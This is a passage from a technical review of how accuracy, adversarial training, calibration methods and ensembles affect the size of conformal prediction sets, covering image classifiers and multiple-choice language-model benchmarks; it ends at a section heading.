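APS kept its coverage by adding dozens of labels, which gives some protection but is little help to someone who has to act on the answer. Under every method, at least one class had no coverage at all. VICReg lost the most coverage on the other altered versions too, which Fillioux and colleagues take as evidence in favour of transformers over convolutional networks. Accuracy on ordinary images doesn't explain the difference, since CLIP's was the lowest of the three. But the three networks differ in pretraining method as well as architecture, so they are weak evidence that architecture is the cause.

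### Language models

The benchmark by Ye and colleagues, described in the previous section, is still one of the most detailed comparisons of accuracy and set size for language models, although its models date from 2023 and early 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them. Two of the six options for each question, "I don't know" and "None of the above", were never correct. Ye and colleagues applied the softmax to each model's logits for the six option letters and averaged the results over three prompt styles and over LAC and APS.

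Averaged over the five tasks, ranking the models by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest set, although some models had larger sets than less accurate ones. Among eleven models of 6 to 14 billion parameters, the six most accurate are in the same order in both rankings, from Qwen-14B (74.0% accuracy, 2.17 options) to Qwen-7B (59.9%, 2.63 options). Below them, InternLM-7B ranks two places lower by set size than by accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.97.

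The disagreements appear on single tasks, and Ye and colleagues single out four pairs of models in which the more accurate one had the larger sets. Their separate results for each score make most of these pairs look less puzzling:

| Task | More accurate model | Less accurate model | Average of both scores | LAC alone | APS alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen-7B (55%) | Llama-2-7B (46%) | 3.26 vs 3.20 | 2.82 vs 3.05 | 3.70 vs 3.35 |
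| Commonsense inference | Qwen-14B (91%) | Yi-6B (77%) | 2.02 vs 1.88 | 1.01 vs 1.53 | 3.03 vs 2.22 |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue | InternLM-7B (44%) | MPT-7B (24%) | 3.63 vs 3.59 | 3.54 vs 3.62 | 3.71 vs 3.55 |
| Summarisation | InternLM-7B (34%) | Falcon-7B (25%) | 4.47 vs 3.92 | 4.43 vs 3.93 | 4.51 vs 3.91 |

In three of the four pairs, the more accurate model has smaller sets under LAC and larger sets only under APS. On commonsense inference, Qwen-14B's APS sets covered 99.2% of the answers when the target was 90%. The likely cause is the version of APS that Ye and colleagues used, which counts a label's own probability in full. A model that is nearly certain of its correct answers gives them scores close to 1, so the threshold is also close to 1. When the model is a little less certain about a question, the set then takes in several extra options before their cumulative probability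 reaches the threshold. The questions the model is most certain about can get empty sets, which the procedure fills with the top option, and this pushes coverage above the target. These effects enlarge the sets of a confident, accurate model more than those of a less confident one.

The result for the summarisation pair holds under both scores. A model that ruled out "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never correct, and guessed among the other four options would need 3.6 options for 90% coverage. InternLM-7B needed 4.47, so it must often have ranked one of those two above the right summary. Accuracy alone would understate this weakness.

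Sets in the Qwen series generally shrank as models grew from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. From 14 to 72 billion they shrank less, and on reading comprehension and dialogue the 72-billion model had larger sets than the 14-billion one despite higher accuracy. In the Llama-2 series, the average set size across tasks fell with every increase in model size, at every error level from 5% to 30%. GPT-4 reached 81.8% accuracy with an average of 1.65 options per set, compared with 63.0% and 3.05 for GPT-3.5. Ye and colleagues estimated GPT-4's probabilities by sampling 50 answers per question.

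Instruction tuning, which trains a base model further to follow requests, usually enlarged the sets. The Llama-2 chat models had larger sets than their base versions at all three model sizes, even with an identical prompt, although accuracy rose for the two smaller models. In the Falcon series, too, sets grew while accuracy rose. For DeepSeek, tuning raised accuracy, but with the base model's prompt it enlarged the sets only for the 7-billion-parameter model. These figures again mix LAC with APS. If tuning makes a model more certain of its answers, some of the increase could come from the APS problem above.

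*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025), a benchmark of vision-language models, found a strong inverse relation between accuracy and set size, and LAC gave the smallest sets for most models. The inverse relation is consistent with the view that more accurate models usually produce smaller sets, with some exceptions.

Open-ended questions are harder to study because the possible answers are unlimited. *TECP* (2025) had each language model produce ten answers and built the prediction set from those. At a 90% target, the sets averaged close to nine answers, and the averages hardly differed between models. Averages so near the maximum of ten could not have differed much, so we can learn little from them about the effect of training. When Ye and colleagues tried a similar experiment with 20 answers per question, coverage fell to between 77% and 89%, because sometimes none of the 20 was correct, so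 the set sizes in that experiment are not comparable with one another.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is several networks trained from different random starting points, with their probabilities averaged. This average is a fixed function of the input, so a user can calibrate it in the usual way and keep the coverage guarantee. The ensemble's cross-entropy is never higher than the average cross-entropy of its members, because the negative logarithm is convex.

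No rule guarantees that an ensemble will produce smaller sets, but it might help. LAC's cut-off depends on the true labels to which the network gives the lowest probabilities. If one network gives a correct label 0.02 and another gives it 0.40, their average of 0.21 is above a cut-off of 0.20, while the first network's probability is below it. Averaging also raises the probabilities of wrong labels that only one member favours, so the sets shrink only if the members disagree more about wrong labels than about right ones. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run. Unlike an ensemble, a mixture-of-experts model trains its parts together and uses only some of them for each piece of text. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, one such model, Mixtral, matched the accuracy of Qwen-14B with slightly smaller sets, 2.03 options against 2.17.

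### What an attack does to the sets

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to make the network fail. In the standard test on images, no pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of its range, which people barely notice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the change by stepping repeatedly in the direction that raises the network's loss. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is usually harder to withstand than PGD.

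If a user calibrates on ordinary images and an attacker then alters the new ones, exchangeability fails and coverage drops. Calibrating on images altered by the same attack restores coverage but makes the sets larger. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on normally trained networks in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*. On unaltered images, the average set held 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. Under attack, it grew almost to the full list of 10 or 100 labels with each of the three conformal methods tested, including one designed to resist attacks. The attack pushes the true label far down the ranking, so a threshold that still includes 90% of true labels also includes nearly all the other labels.

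Adversarial training is the usual defence. At each step, it first attacks the training images and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered versions correctly:

minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum runs over all changes δ within the limit

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ℓ for the cross-entropy. Two popular variants are designed to increase robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on attacked images. TRADES penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies.

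Liu and colleagues compared the three on an adversarially pretrained ResNet-50, using APS and a 90% coverage target. Each cell gives the average set size, with robust accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset (classes) | Standard, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack | MART, AutoAttack | Standard, PGD | TRADES, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 2.54 (47.8%) | 2.49 (50.5%) | 3.07 (48.7%) | 3.10 (50.2%) | 3.31 (53.1%) |
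| CIFAR-100 (100) | 14.29 (24.9%) | 12.22 (26.3%) | 15.26 (27.4%) | 23.79 (28.5%) | 27.60 (32.1%) |
| Caltech-256 (257) | 23.73 (43.4%) | 22.82 (43.7%) | 28.89 (44.6%) | 43.20 (47.5%) | 44.80 (47.1%) |
| Bird species (200) | 17.75 (23.3%) | 22.29 (22.3%) | 25.01 (24.0%) | 37.37 (26.3%) | 52.18 (27.8%) |

MART had the highest robust accuracy on three of the four datasets under AutoAttack and the largest sets on all four. TRADES produced smaller sets than standard adversarial training on three datasets under AutoAttack, but larger sets on all four under PGD.

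The PGD columns are probably the fairer comparison, because coverage under PGD stayed within about 1.5 points of the target, while under AutoAttack it ranged from 91.8% to 95.3%. Coverage would not overshoot this much if the calibration and test images were exchangeable, so the AutoAttack thresholds may come from images under a different attack. On CIFAR-100 under PGD, TRADES raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points and enlarged the sets by 16%.

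### Training for robustness and small sets together

Liu and colleagues attribute the larger sets to two properties of the network's output. The first is its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the labels. Networks trained with TRADES and MART both had higher output entropy than those trained with standard adversarial training, which makes sets larger. The second is the rank of the true label when the network is wrong.

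Their remedy has two parts, which a developer can use separately or together. One adds 0.3 times the entropy of the output to the loss. The other multiplies each image's loss by one plus a Beta density evaluated at the fraction of classes ranked above the true label. With 100 classes and one of their settings (a = 1.1, b = 5), a correctly classified image has a weight of 1, an image whose true label ranks second has about 4.8, and one whose true label ranks 51st has about 1.4. Training therefore gives near misses the most weight and adds little weight to images that the model is unlikely ever to classify correctly.

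Under PGD, the weighting did not change set size on CIFAR-10. It reduced the sets by 5% on CIFAR-100, 6% on the bird dataset and 18% on Caltech-256, where the average fell from 43.20 labels to 35.39. The entropy term reduced set size by 2% to 7%. Both methods also reduced set size on CIFAR-100 under an attack that raises the output's entropy instead of the loss. A weighting in the style of focal loss, which gives more weight to the hardest images, increased the average CIFAR-100 set from 23.79 labels to 27.24.

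These methods lose some accuracy on Caltech-256. The weighting lowered robust accuracy from 47.5% to 45.4%. Adding the entropy term to TRADES cut the average set from 44.80 labels to 38.83, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 69.6% to 57.2%. Liu and colleagues regard accuracy as irrelevant for someone who will use the sets, which is reasonable if nobody looks at the top answer alone.

They also prove that a weighted loss of this kind, multiplied by constants that depend on the network, is an upper bound on the expected set size. The proof uses the average rank of the true label. Lowering the loss can change the constants, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the sets shrink. The experiments are a better reason than the theorem to use the method.

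### When adversarial training shrinks the sets

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, compare adversarial training with ordinary training, using the LAC score. Their argument counts wrong labels. Let P be the probability the network gives the true label, and t the probability cut-off for entering the set. The other K − 1 labels share the remaining 1 − P, and the analysis treats every way of dividing it as equally likely. A wrong label enters the set only if its share of that remainder is at least t/(1 − P), which gives

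expected wrong labels ≤ (K − 1) · (1 − t/(1 − P))^(K − 2)

With ten classes and a cut-off of 0.1, the bound is 1.5 wrong labels at P = 0.5 and 0.35 at P = 0.7. Adversarial training should therefore shrink the sets for attacked images when it raises the true label's probability, and a higher cut-off would shrink them further. (The paper prints its central inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion follows once the sign is corrected.)

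The argument's weak point is its assumption about how the remaining probability is divided. Real networks tend to put it on a few similar classes, and an attack often raises the probability of one particular wrong label. The argument also uses only the true label's probability and the cut-off, but Liu and colleagues found that two adversarially trained networks can differ in set size because one spreads the rest of its probability more evenly.

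In Qian and Xing's experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and handwritten digits, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer had substantially smaller sets under attack after adversarial training than after ordinary training. They also dropped the assumption that the user knows the attack's strength in advance, which Liu and colleagues name as a limitation of their study. Calibrating on more strongly attacked images raises the threshold, which enlarges the sets and increases coverage. Calibrating at a strength of 8/255 therefore gives roughly the intended coverage for attacks near that strength, too much for weaker ones and too little for stronger ones.

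Stronger attacks also make the sets larger, even after adversarial training. On Caltech-256, Liu and colleagues' standard adversarially trained network averaged 21.9 labels when the limit on pixel changes was 4/255, 43.2 at 8/255 and 136.9 at 16/255. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, the same kind of training gave sets averaging 6.19 labels, compared with 2.39 for the ordinary network. Coverage was 93.3%, above the target, so part of that difference comes from a threshold that was too high for unaltered images. The rest arises because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on such images.

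## Training for calibrated confidence and its effect on set size

Unlike adversarial training, training for calibrated confidence usually doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary images. But experiments that tested whether better probabilities give better prediction sets found that APS sets grew and LAC sets hardly changed. It was reasonable to expect smaller sets, because LAC gives the smallest average sets when a network's probabilities are the true ones, and APS gives even coverage under the same condition. Many researchers have assumed that better probabilities give better sets. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* applied temperature scaling before computing its scores, and several later studies did the same.

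### Ways to soften a network's confidence

Cross-entropy training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct label, which is one source of overconfidence.

Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target probability away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the target is 1 − ε + ε/K for the correct label and ε/K for each of the others. With 100 classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.901 and 0.001. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by ln(901), or about 6.8, and a larger gap raises the loss.

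Mixup blends two random training images, for example 70% cat and 30% lorry, and sets the target to 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for lorry. The network is therefore trained on fewer examples for which complete certainty is correct.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes surer of the correct label:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

Here p is the probability the network gives the correct label, and γ is a setting, often 2. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.9, so raising the correct label's probability from 0.9 towards 1 reduces the loss very little.

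Bayesian methods replace the single trained value of each weight with a probability distribution over values that fit the data. The network's prediction is then an average over many draws of the weights, and it is less extreme where the predictions from different draws vary. The exact distribution is infeasible to compute for a deep network, so the Laplace approximation trains the network in the usual way and then fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss rises slowly and narrow where it rises fast.

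Temperature scaling, described earlier, calibrates a network after training, whereas these methods do so during training. Vector scaling extends it by fitting separate parameters for each class, and can change the order of the labels.

### One network in seven versions

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and compared it with six versions calibrated in different ways. They used 2,000 of the 10,000 test images to fit the post-hoc methods, 2,000 to set the conformal threshold and 6,000 to test, and repeated each experiment 20 times. RAPS used a weak penalty of 0.001 per rank. Coverage matched the target in every case.

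| Version | Accuracy | ECE | APS size, 90% | RAPS size, 90% | APS size, 95% | RAPS size, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 8.79% | 4.91 | 2.56 | 11.1 | 6.95 |
| Label smoothing | 78% | 4.39% | 11.9 | 9.50 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| Mixup | 78% | 2.96% | 12.5 | 10.2 | 20.1 | 15.5 |
| Bayesian (Laplace) | 77% | 4.30% | 7.55 | 6.46 | 15.6 | 9.34 |
| Temperature scaling | 77% | 3.62% | 6.69 | 3.58 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
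| Platt scaling | 77% | 3.81% | 7.75 | 3.72 | 13.9 | 11.0 |
| Vector scaling | 77% | 4.06% | 7.35 | 3.85 | 11.3 | 8.70 |

Every calibration method lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) and enlarged the sets. Label smoothing halved the ECE and mixup cut it by two thirds. Both also raised accuracy by one percentage point, which should have made the sets smaller. But the average number of wrong labels in an adaptive prediction set (APS) at 90% coverage rose from about 4.0 to 11.0 with label smoothing and to 11.6 with mixup.

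Xi and colleagues describe this as an inverse relationship between calibration and set size. In the table, this holds between the uncalibrated version and the calibrated ones, but not among the calibrated ones. Label smoothing has the highest ECE of the six and nearly the largest sets, while temperature scaling has a lower ECE and much smaller sets. So ECE alone doesn't determine set size, and how a method redistributes probability probably matters more. Label smoothing gives every wrong label the same target. If a network with 100 classes hit the targets above exactly, an APS threshold of 0.95 would admit the top label and about 49 others, each adding 0.001 to the total. Real outputs don't hit the targets exactly, but a similarly flat tail would explain why label smoothing enlarges the sets more than temperature scaling does.

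The smaller differences in the table are less secure. In another comparison in the same paper, an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 has average sets of 5.61 labels for APS and 4.71 for RAPS, with the same penalty and target. The two RAPS baselines, 2.56 and 4.71, are further apart than the baseline and the temperature-scaled network are in the table. The increases from label smoothing and mixup are far too large for this to explain. (Platt scaling also needs a caveat. As Xi and colleagues write it, the method multiplies the logits by one number and adds another that is the same for every class. The added number cancels in the softmax, which leaves temperature scaling, so the gap between those two rows must come from the fitting or from a different implementation.)

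For LAC, Xi and colleagues tested three other networks on CIFAR-100 and found no clear relation:

| Network | Uncalibrated | Vector scaling | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.23 | 2.42 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.65 |

The comparison covers only post-hoc methods. It leaves out label smoothing and mixup, which had by far the largest effect on APS, so it doesn't show whether they would help or hurt with LAC. Both change the network's weights and therefore the ranking of the labels, so their effect can't be inferred from the small effect of a temperature.

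### Temperature scaling on six networks

Dabah and Tirer studied temperature scaling alone in more detail. They chose the temperature that minimised ECE on a separate tenth of the validation images, then compared the sets before and after scaling at a 90% coverage target. The last column gives the coverage gap in the worst 5% of classes, a measure introduced earlier.

| Network | Fitted temperature | LAC size | APS size | RAPS size | APS class gap (points) |
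|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |
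| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 1.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 0.94 → 1.05 | 3.0 → 2.2 |

All six networks were overconfident, so every fitted temperature was above 1. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a combination Xi and colleagues also used, APS sets grew by 72% while LAC sets stayed near 1.6 labels, which agrees in direction with their result. The growth came from many images, not a few extreme ones. About a third of the images got larger sets, about half kept sets of the same size, and the rest got smaller sets but lost much less than the others gained.

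Most of the increase in set size for the DenseNet on ImageNet is probably noise. The average APS set grew by 1.7 labels after temperature scaling, even though a temperature of 1.02 hardly changes the probabilities. When Dabah and Tirer doubled the conformal calibration set, the average was 13.1 before scaling and 13.3 after. The ResNet-152 result is more reliable. With three sizes of calibration set, its averages ranged from 6.3 to 7.3 before scaling and from 10.3 to 12.5 after.

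Temperature scaling probably also accounts for part of the advantage of RAPS over APS in the comparison of scoring rules earlier in this report. In the study that introduced RAPS, the APS sets were computed after temperature scaling and averaged 10.4 labels for a ResNet-152. That is close to Dabah and Tirer's average after temperature scaling and well above their average before it.

At a 95% coverage target, the LAC results are less stable than the table suggests. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the average set size from 3.97 labels to 2.21 for the ResNet-50 and from 4.89 to 4.23 for the DenseNet. On ImageNet, set sizes barely changed. Dabah and Tirer regard the effect on LAC as negligible, which is true at a 90% target. The CIFAR-100 results suggest that a better temperature can sometimes help LAC when the target is strict, though they come from only two networks.

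### Seventeen foundation models

Overconfident networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 are no longer typical, so it matters whether the effect appears in large pretrained models. Fillioux and colleagues applied a temperature of 1.1 to 17 frozen vision models with linear classifiers on ImageNet. They had no separate validation set for fitting the temperature, so they tried 14 values and kept the one that usually gave well-calibrated models.

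APS sets grew for all 17 models, by 17% to 43%. The DINOv2 models had the largest relative increases, with the average for DINOv2-L rising from 6.77 to 9.67 labels. For three models, two of them convolutional versions of CLIP, the temperature made the ECE worse, but their APS sets still grew. Softer probabilities were therefore enough to enlarge the sets, even without better calibration. LAC sets changed by at most 0.05 labels.

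With RAPS, the average set grew for ten models, stayed the same for two and shrank for five. Those five were mostly weaker models, such as the smaller DINO model, where the average fell from 4.23 labels to 3.99. Fillioux and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 per rank, a hundred times the penalty Xi and colleagues used. With a penalty that strong, small probabilities have little influence on the sets, so a temperature that raises them enlarges the sets less.

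They also tried histogram binning, which sorts predictions into 100 bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. This brought the ECE of the DINOv2 models almost to zero. But for the base CLIP model, the average LAC set grew from 3.03 labels to 148, and the average APS set from 9.50 to 337. The sets probably grew because binning gives many labels the same probability, so a set that includes one of them must include all the others. Like the classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1, the binned models have a low ECE but do little to distinguish plausible labels from implausible ones.

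Fillioux and colleagues connect these findings with their results on adapting CLIP with a few labelled images per class. This adaptation is known to worsen calibration, and it made the sets smaller. Worse calibration probably doesn't explain most of that reduction, because the reduction was as large under LAC, which temperature scaling barely affects, and the adapted models were also more accurate.

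### How a temperature changes the scores

A network with four classes produces the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the probabilities at three temperatures and the APS scores, which count the label's own probability in full.

| Temperature | Probabilities | APS scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.865, 0.117, 0.016, 0.002 | 0.865, 0.982, 0.998, 1 |
| 1 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 0.644, 0.881, 0.968, 1 |
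| 2 | 0.455, 0.276, 0.167, 0.102 | 0.455, 0.731, 0.898, 1 |

The APS score of the label ranked r is the total probability of the top r labels. As the temperature T falls, this score rises for every label except the last, whose score is always 1. Xi and colleagues prove this for any logits, as do Dabah and Tirer. The ratio of a lower-ranked label's probability to a higher-ranked label's is exp(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. Lowering T reduces this ratio, so the total probability of the top r labels rises.

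The effect on set size also depends on the threshold, which moves because the calibration examples go through the same change. Suppose the threshold at T = 0.5 is 0.99, which admits two labels in the example. At T = 1 the third label's score is 0.968. If the threshold falls only to 0.98, the set gains a label, but if it falls to 0.95, the set stays at two. A set grows only if the score of its next label falls further than the threshold does.

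Dabah and Tirer explain why this is the usual outcome. At a 90% target, the threshold comes from a hard calibration image, whose probability is already spread widely, so softening changes it little. A typical image has one dominant label, and softening moves probability from that label to the tail. The typical scores therefore drop by more than the threshold does, and the APS sets of typical images include more of the tail.

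With LAC, the threshold shifts to offset most of the temperature's effect. In the example, probability cut-offs of 0.05 at T = 0.5, 0.15 at T = 1 and 0.20 at T = 2 all return the same two labels. The sets depend only on how a score ranks all the image-label pairs. A higher temperature raises the small probabilities of every image, so a pair that LAC ranked above another usually stays above it. An APS score adds up many probabilities, and two images with the same top probability can have very different tails, so changing the temperature reorders many more pairs. Xi and colleagues found LAC sets smallest at temperatures near 1 and larger at low ones, so sharpening doesn't help LAC either.

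Temperature scaling has little effect on set size for very accurate networks. Dabah and Tirer show that if a set always contains the network's top label, changing the temperature can affect coverage only on misclassified images. The CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about 5% of images, so the top label alone can meet a 90% coverage target, and the sets can grow only slightly.

### What the theorems explain

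Xi and colleagues go further and state a theorem about set size. For any temperature t below a starting temperature t₀,

E|C(X)| ≤ K − Σₖ c₁ · (2ε(k, t))^γ

where ε(k, t) is the rise in the APS score of class k when the temperature falls from t₀ to t, and c₁ and γ are constants between 0 and 1. Lower temperatures give larger rises and so a lower bound on the right. They conclude that lower temperatures give smaller sets.

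An upper bound on set size can fall while the size itself rises, so the conclusion doesn't follow unless the bound is close to the true size, and it isn't. On ImageNet, most of the 1,000 labels have APS scores near 1 at any temperature, because the labels ranked above them already hold nearly all the probability. If the scores rise by 0.02 on average and both constants are 1, the bound is 960 labels. With γ = 0.5 it is 800, while the actual sets average fewer than 20.

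The proof also has problems. It assumes that, for each class, the cumulative distributions of scores at the two temperatures differ by at least a fixed positive amount at every point. This fails at 1, where both distributions equal 1 because no score is higher. A later step is meant to bound the probability that a label leaves the set when the temperature falls, but it uses the conditions for a label that joins the set. The result about scores is sound, but the evidence about sets comes from the sweep over temperatures. For a VGG-16 network on ImageNet, lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the average APS set from about 20 labels to 5.

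Dabah and Tirer's theorem supports their explanation only locally. It assumes that the same hard image sets the threshold before and after scaling, and it shows that the drop in score grows with a small step from that image's output towards a more decisive one. It also requires a high temperature, which is T > 12 for an output over 1,000 classes with 0.15 on the top label and the rest spread evenly. An uneven tail raises the requirement because the formula contains the inverse of every probability. The fitted temperatures were between 1.02 and 1.80, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases it is meant to explain. Dabah and Tirer present it as reasoning for why the effect is likely, which is about as much as it can support.

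### Extreme temperatures

Lower temperatures can give smaller APS sets, but very low temperatures fail because computers store numbers with limited precision. At T = 0.05, the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 60, 40, 20 and 0. The second label's probability is about two billionths, which is too small to change a number near 1 in the usual single-precision format, so all four labels have a score of exactly 1. Once this happens to enough calibration images, the threshold reaches 1. Labels whose scores have rounded to 1 can then enter the sets together, however low the network ranked them.

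Xi and colleagues saw this with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. As the temperature fell from 0.2 to 0.12, the sets grew and coverage rose above the target. Dabah and Tirer found the same with a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and kept the temperature at 0.3 or higher in their main experiments.

The trend must also reverse at high temperatures. As the temperature grows without limit, every probability approaches 1/K and the APS score of the label ranked r approaches r/K. Only the rank then matters, as in the rank-only score described earlier, and a ResNet-152 on ImageNet needs about 2.6 labels per image for 90% coverage, well below the 6.34 that Dabah and Tirer measured at T = 1 and the 11.1 at T = 1.23. The average APS set size for this network must therefore rise and then fall again as the temperature increases. The scores fall throughout, which confirms that falling scores alone do not determine set size.

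### More even coverage in return

With APS and RAPS, the larger sets come with more even coverage across classes. For all six networks in Dabah and Tirer's table, temperature scaling reduced the APS coverage gap in the worst-covered classes, and RAPS showed the same pattern. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the gap fell from 12.6 points to 9.0 with APS and from 11.7 to 7.9 with RAPS. With so few test images per class, chance alone would produce a gap of about 8 points, so coverage after scaling was nearly as even across classes as this measurement could show. With LAC, the gap rose for some networks and fell for others, by about a point or less.

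Fillioux and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect. At a temperature of 1.1, APS coverage of the worst-covered class improved for 15 of the 17 models, usually by one to three points. For the base CLIP model, the average coverage gap across classes was 0.0567 at T = 1.1, close to the lowest value at any temperature tried, 0.0561. Under RAPS, the gap kept falling at higher temperatures. It makes sense that APS should do best near the calibrated temperature, because it is designed for true probabilities.

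The right balance between even coverage and small sets depends on the use. Fillioux and colleagues prefer more even coverage, up to a point, in critical settings such as medical diagnosis, and smaller sets where errors are less serious. A user who wants only small sets has little reason to sharpen the probabilities for APS, since LAC already gives smaller sets.

Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures, one for the confidence shown to the user and another for the conformal scores. The images set aside for fitting the first can also be used to measure how set size and class coverage change with the second, without affecting the coverage guarantee. In a test with RAPS on ImageNet, 10% of the validation images were enough to reproduce the curves from the full experiment. Xi and colleagues fit the temperature for the conformal scores automatically to produce small sets, using a method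 that a later section compares with retraining.

### Recalibrating an ensemble

A single temperature makes every prediction softer or sharper together. Calibration can do more when the probabilities come from an ensemble, because the networks' disagreement carries information about which inputs are difficult. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use this information with two fitted numbers instead of one. If f_m is the vector of logits from network m and f̄ is the average over the networks, each network's logits become

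((1 − c₂) · f̄ + c₂ · f_m) / c₁

and the ensemble averages the softmax probabilities that result. The number c₁ is an ordinary temperature. The number c₂ stretches the disagreement between the networks when it is above 1 and shrinks it when it is below 1. The method picks the pair that minimises cross-entropy on held-out data.

Suppose two networks classify images using two labels. On one image, both networks put the first label's logit 2 above the second's, so each gives the first label a probability of 0.88, and the average is 0.88 for any value of c₂. On another image, one network puts the first label's logit 4 above the second's, and the other network gives the two labels equal logits. The average is 0.74 without adjustment. With c₂ = 2, the logit differences become 6 and −2, and the average falls to 0.56. The method lowers confidence only on the image where the networks disagree, whereas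 a single temperature that lowered it there would also lower it on the first image.

Heiss and colleagues tested the method on six text-classification tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. Their ensembles combined 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They measured the average number of labels needed for 99% coverage, or 99.9% on one easy dataset. The sets were up to 20% smaller than those from other calibration methods. An ensemble of five with the new method often did better than an uncalibrated or temperature-scaled ensemble of 50, and took about a tenth of the computation to run.

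The standard approach, applying a temperature to the averaged probabilities, lowered the cross-entropy but rarely improved anything else. Applying a temperature to each network before averaging gave significantly smaller sets, and so did the two-number method. This agrees with the single-network results. A temperature on the final output does not change how the labels rank for each image, but a change made before averaging can alter both that ranking and the order of images from most to least certain.

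Calibration and small sets are therefore compatible, but the comparison has limits. The main results give one set size for each method and don't separate LAC from APS, so it is unclear whether APS sets would avoid the growth that the other studies found. The coverage targets are also much stricter than 90%, and LAC benefited most from temperature scaling at strict targets in Dabah and Tirer's CIFAR-100 results.

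### Calibration work that leaves out set size

Some of the work that trains networks most directly for calibration omits set size. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026), a doctoral thesis, adds a penalty on calibration error to the loss of a Bayesian network. A further term trains the network to have low confidence on unfamiliar images, and a selection step rejects inputs on which the network's confidence is predicted to be wrong. The experiments use CIFAR-100, with images from another dataset as the unfamiliar ones. Huang reports accuracy, ECE and the rate at which the network detects unfamiliar images, but not the size of conformal sets. Other chapters use conformal prediction, and according to the abstract, poor models give uninformative sets.

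Xi and colleagues list focal loss among the methods for calibration but don't include it in their comparison. The results for label smoothing and mixup suggest that focal loss might enlarge APS sets too, since it also discourages very high confidence. The effect on LAC is harder to guess. Testing these effects would require training the same network with and without each method and applying both scores at one error level. The training would have to be repeated several times, because the set sizes of Xi and colleagues' two ResNet-50 baselines differ by 0.7 labels under APS and 2.2 under RAPS.

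## Conformal training: putting set size into the loss

Conformal training puts prediction set size into the loss, so each weight update pushes towards smaller sets. Label smoothing, mixup and temperature scaling instead change a network's probabilities without taking set size into account. The best-known version of conformal training is ConfTr, which Stutz and colleagues published in 2021. At a 99% coverage target, it made their LAC sets 2% to 19% smaller but sometimes lowered accuracy.

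### Why set size is hard to train on

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes when that weight moves slightly, but a slight move usually leaves the set size unchanged. If the probability cut-off is 0.20 and a wrong label has a probability of 0.25, lowering that probability to 0.24 is progress, but the set stays the same and the gradient is zero. When the probability crosses 0.20, the set size drops by one, and at that point it has no gradient.

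The cut-off also depends on the weights. Suppose the cut-off is 0.20 and training lowers the probability of every label near it. The sets become smaller at that cut-off, but some of the labels they lose are correct, so the next calibration lowers the cut-off and many of the wrong labels return. The sets stay smaller only if training lowers the probabilities of wrong labels relative to those of correct ones.

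Unlike the label count, the cut-off has a usable gradient, though a noisy one. Noorani, Romero and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction* that, when no scores tie, the cut-off is the score of one calibration example, so its gradient is the gradient of that example's score. With many calibration examples this gradient is right on average, but it remains noisy however many there are, because it still comes from a single example. A larger batch therefore makes the cut-off more accurate without improving the accuracy of its gradient.

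### Bellotti's fixed threshold

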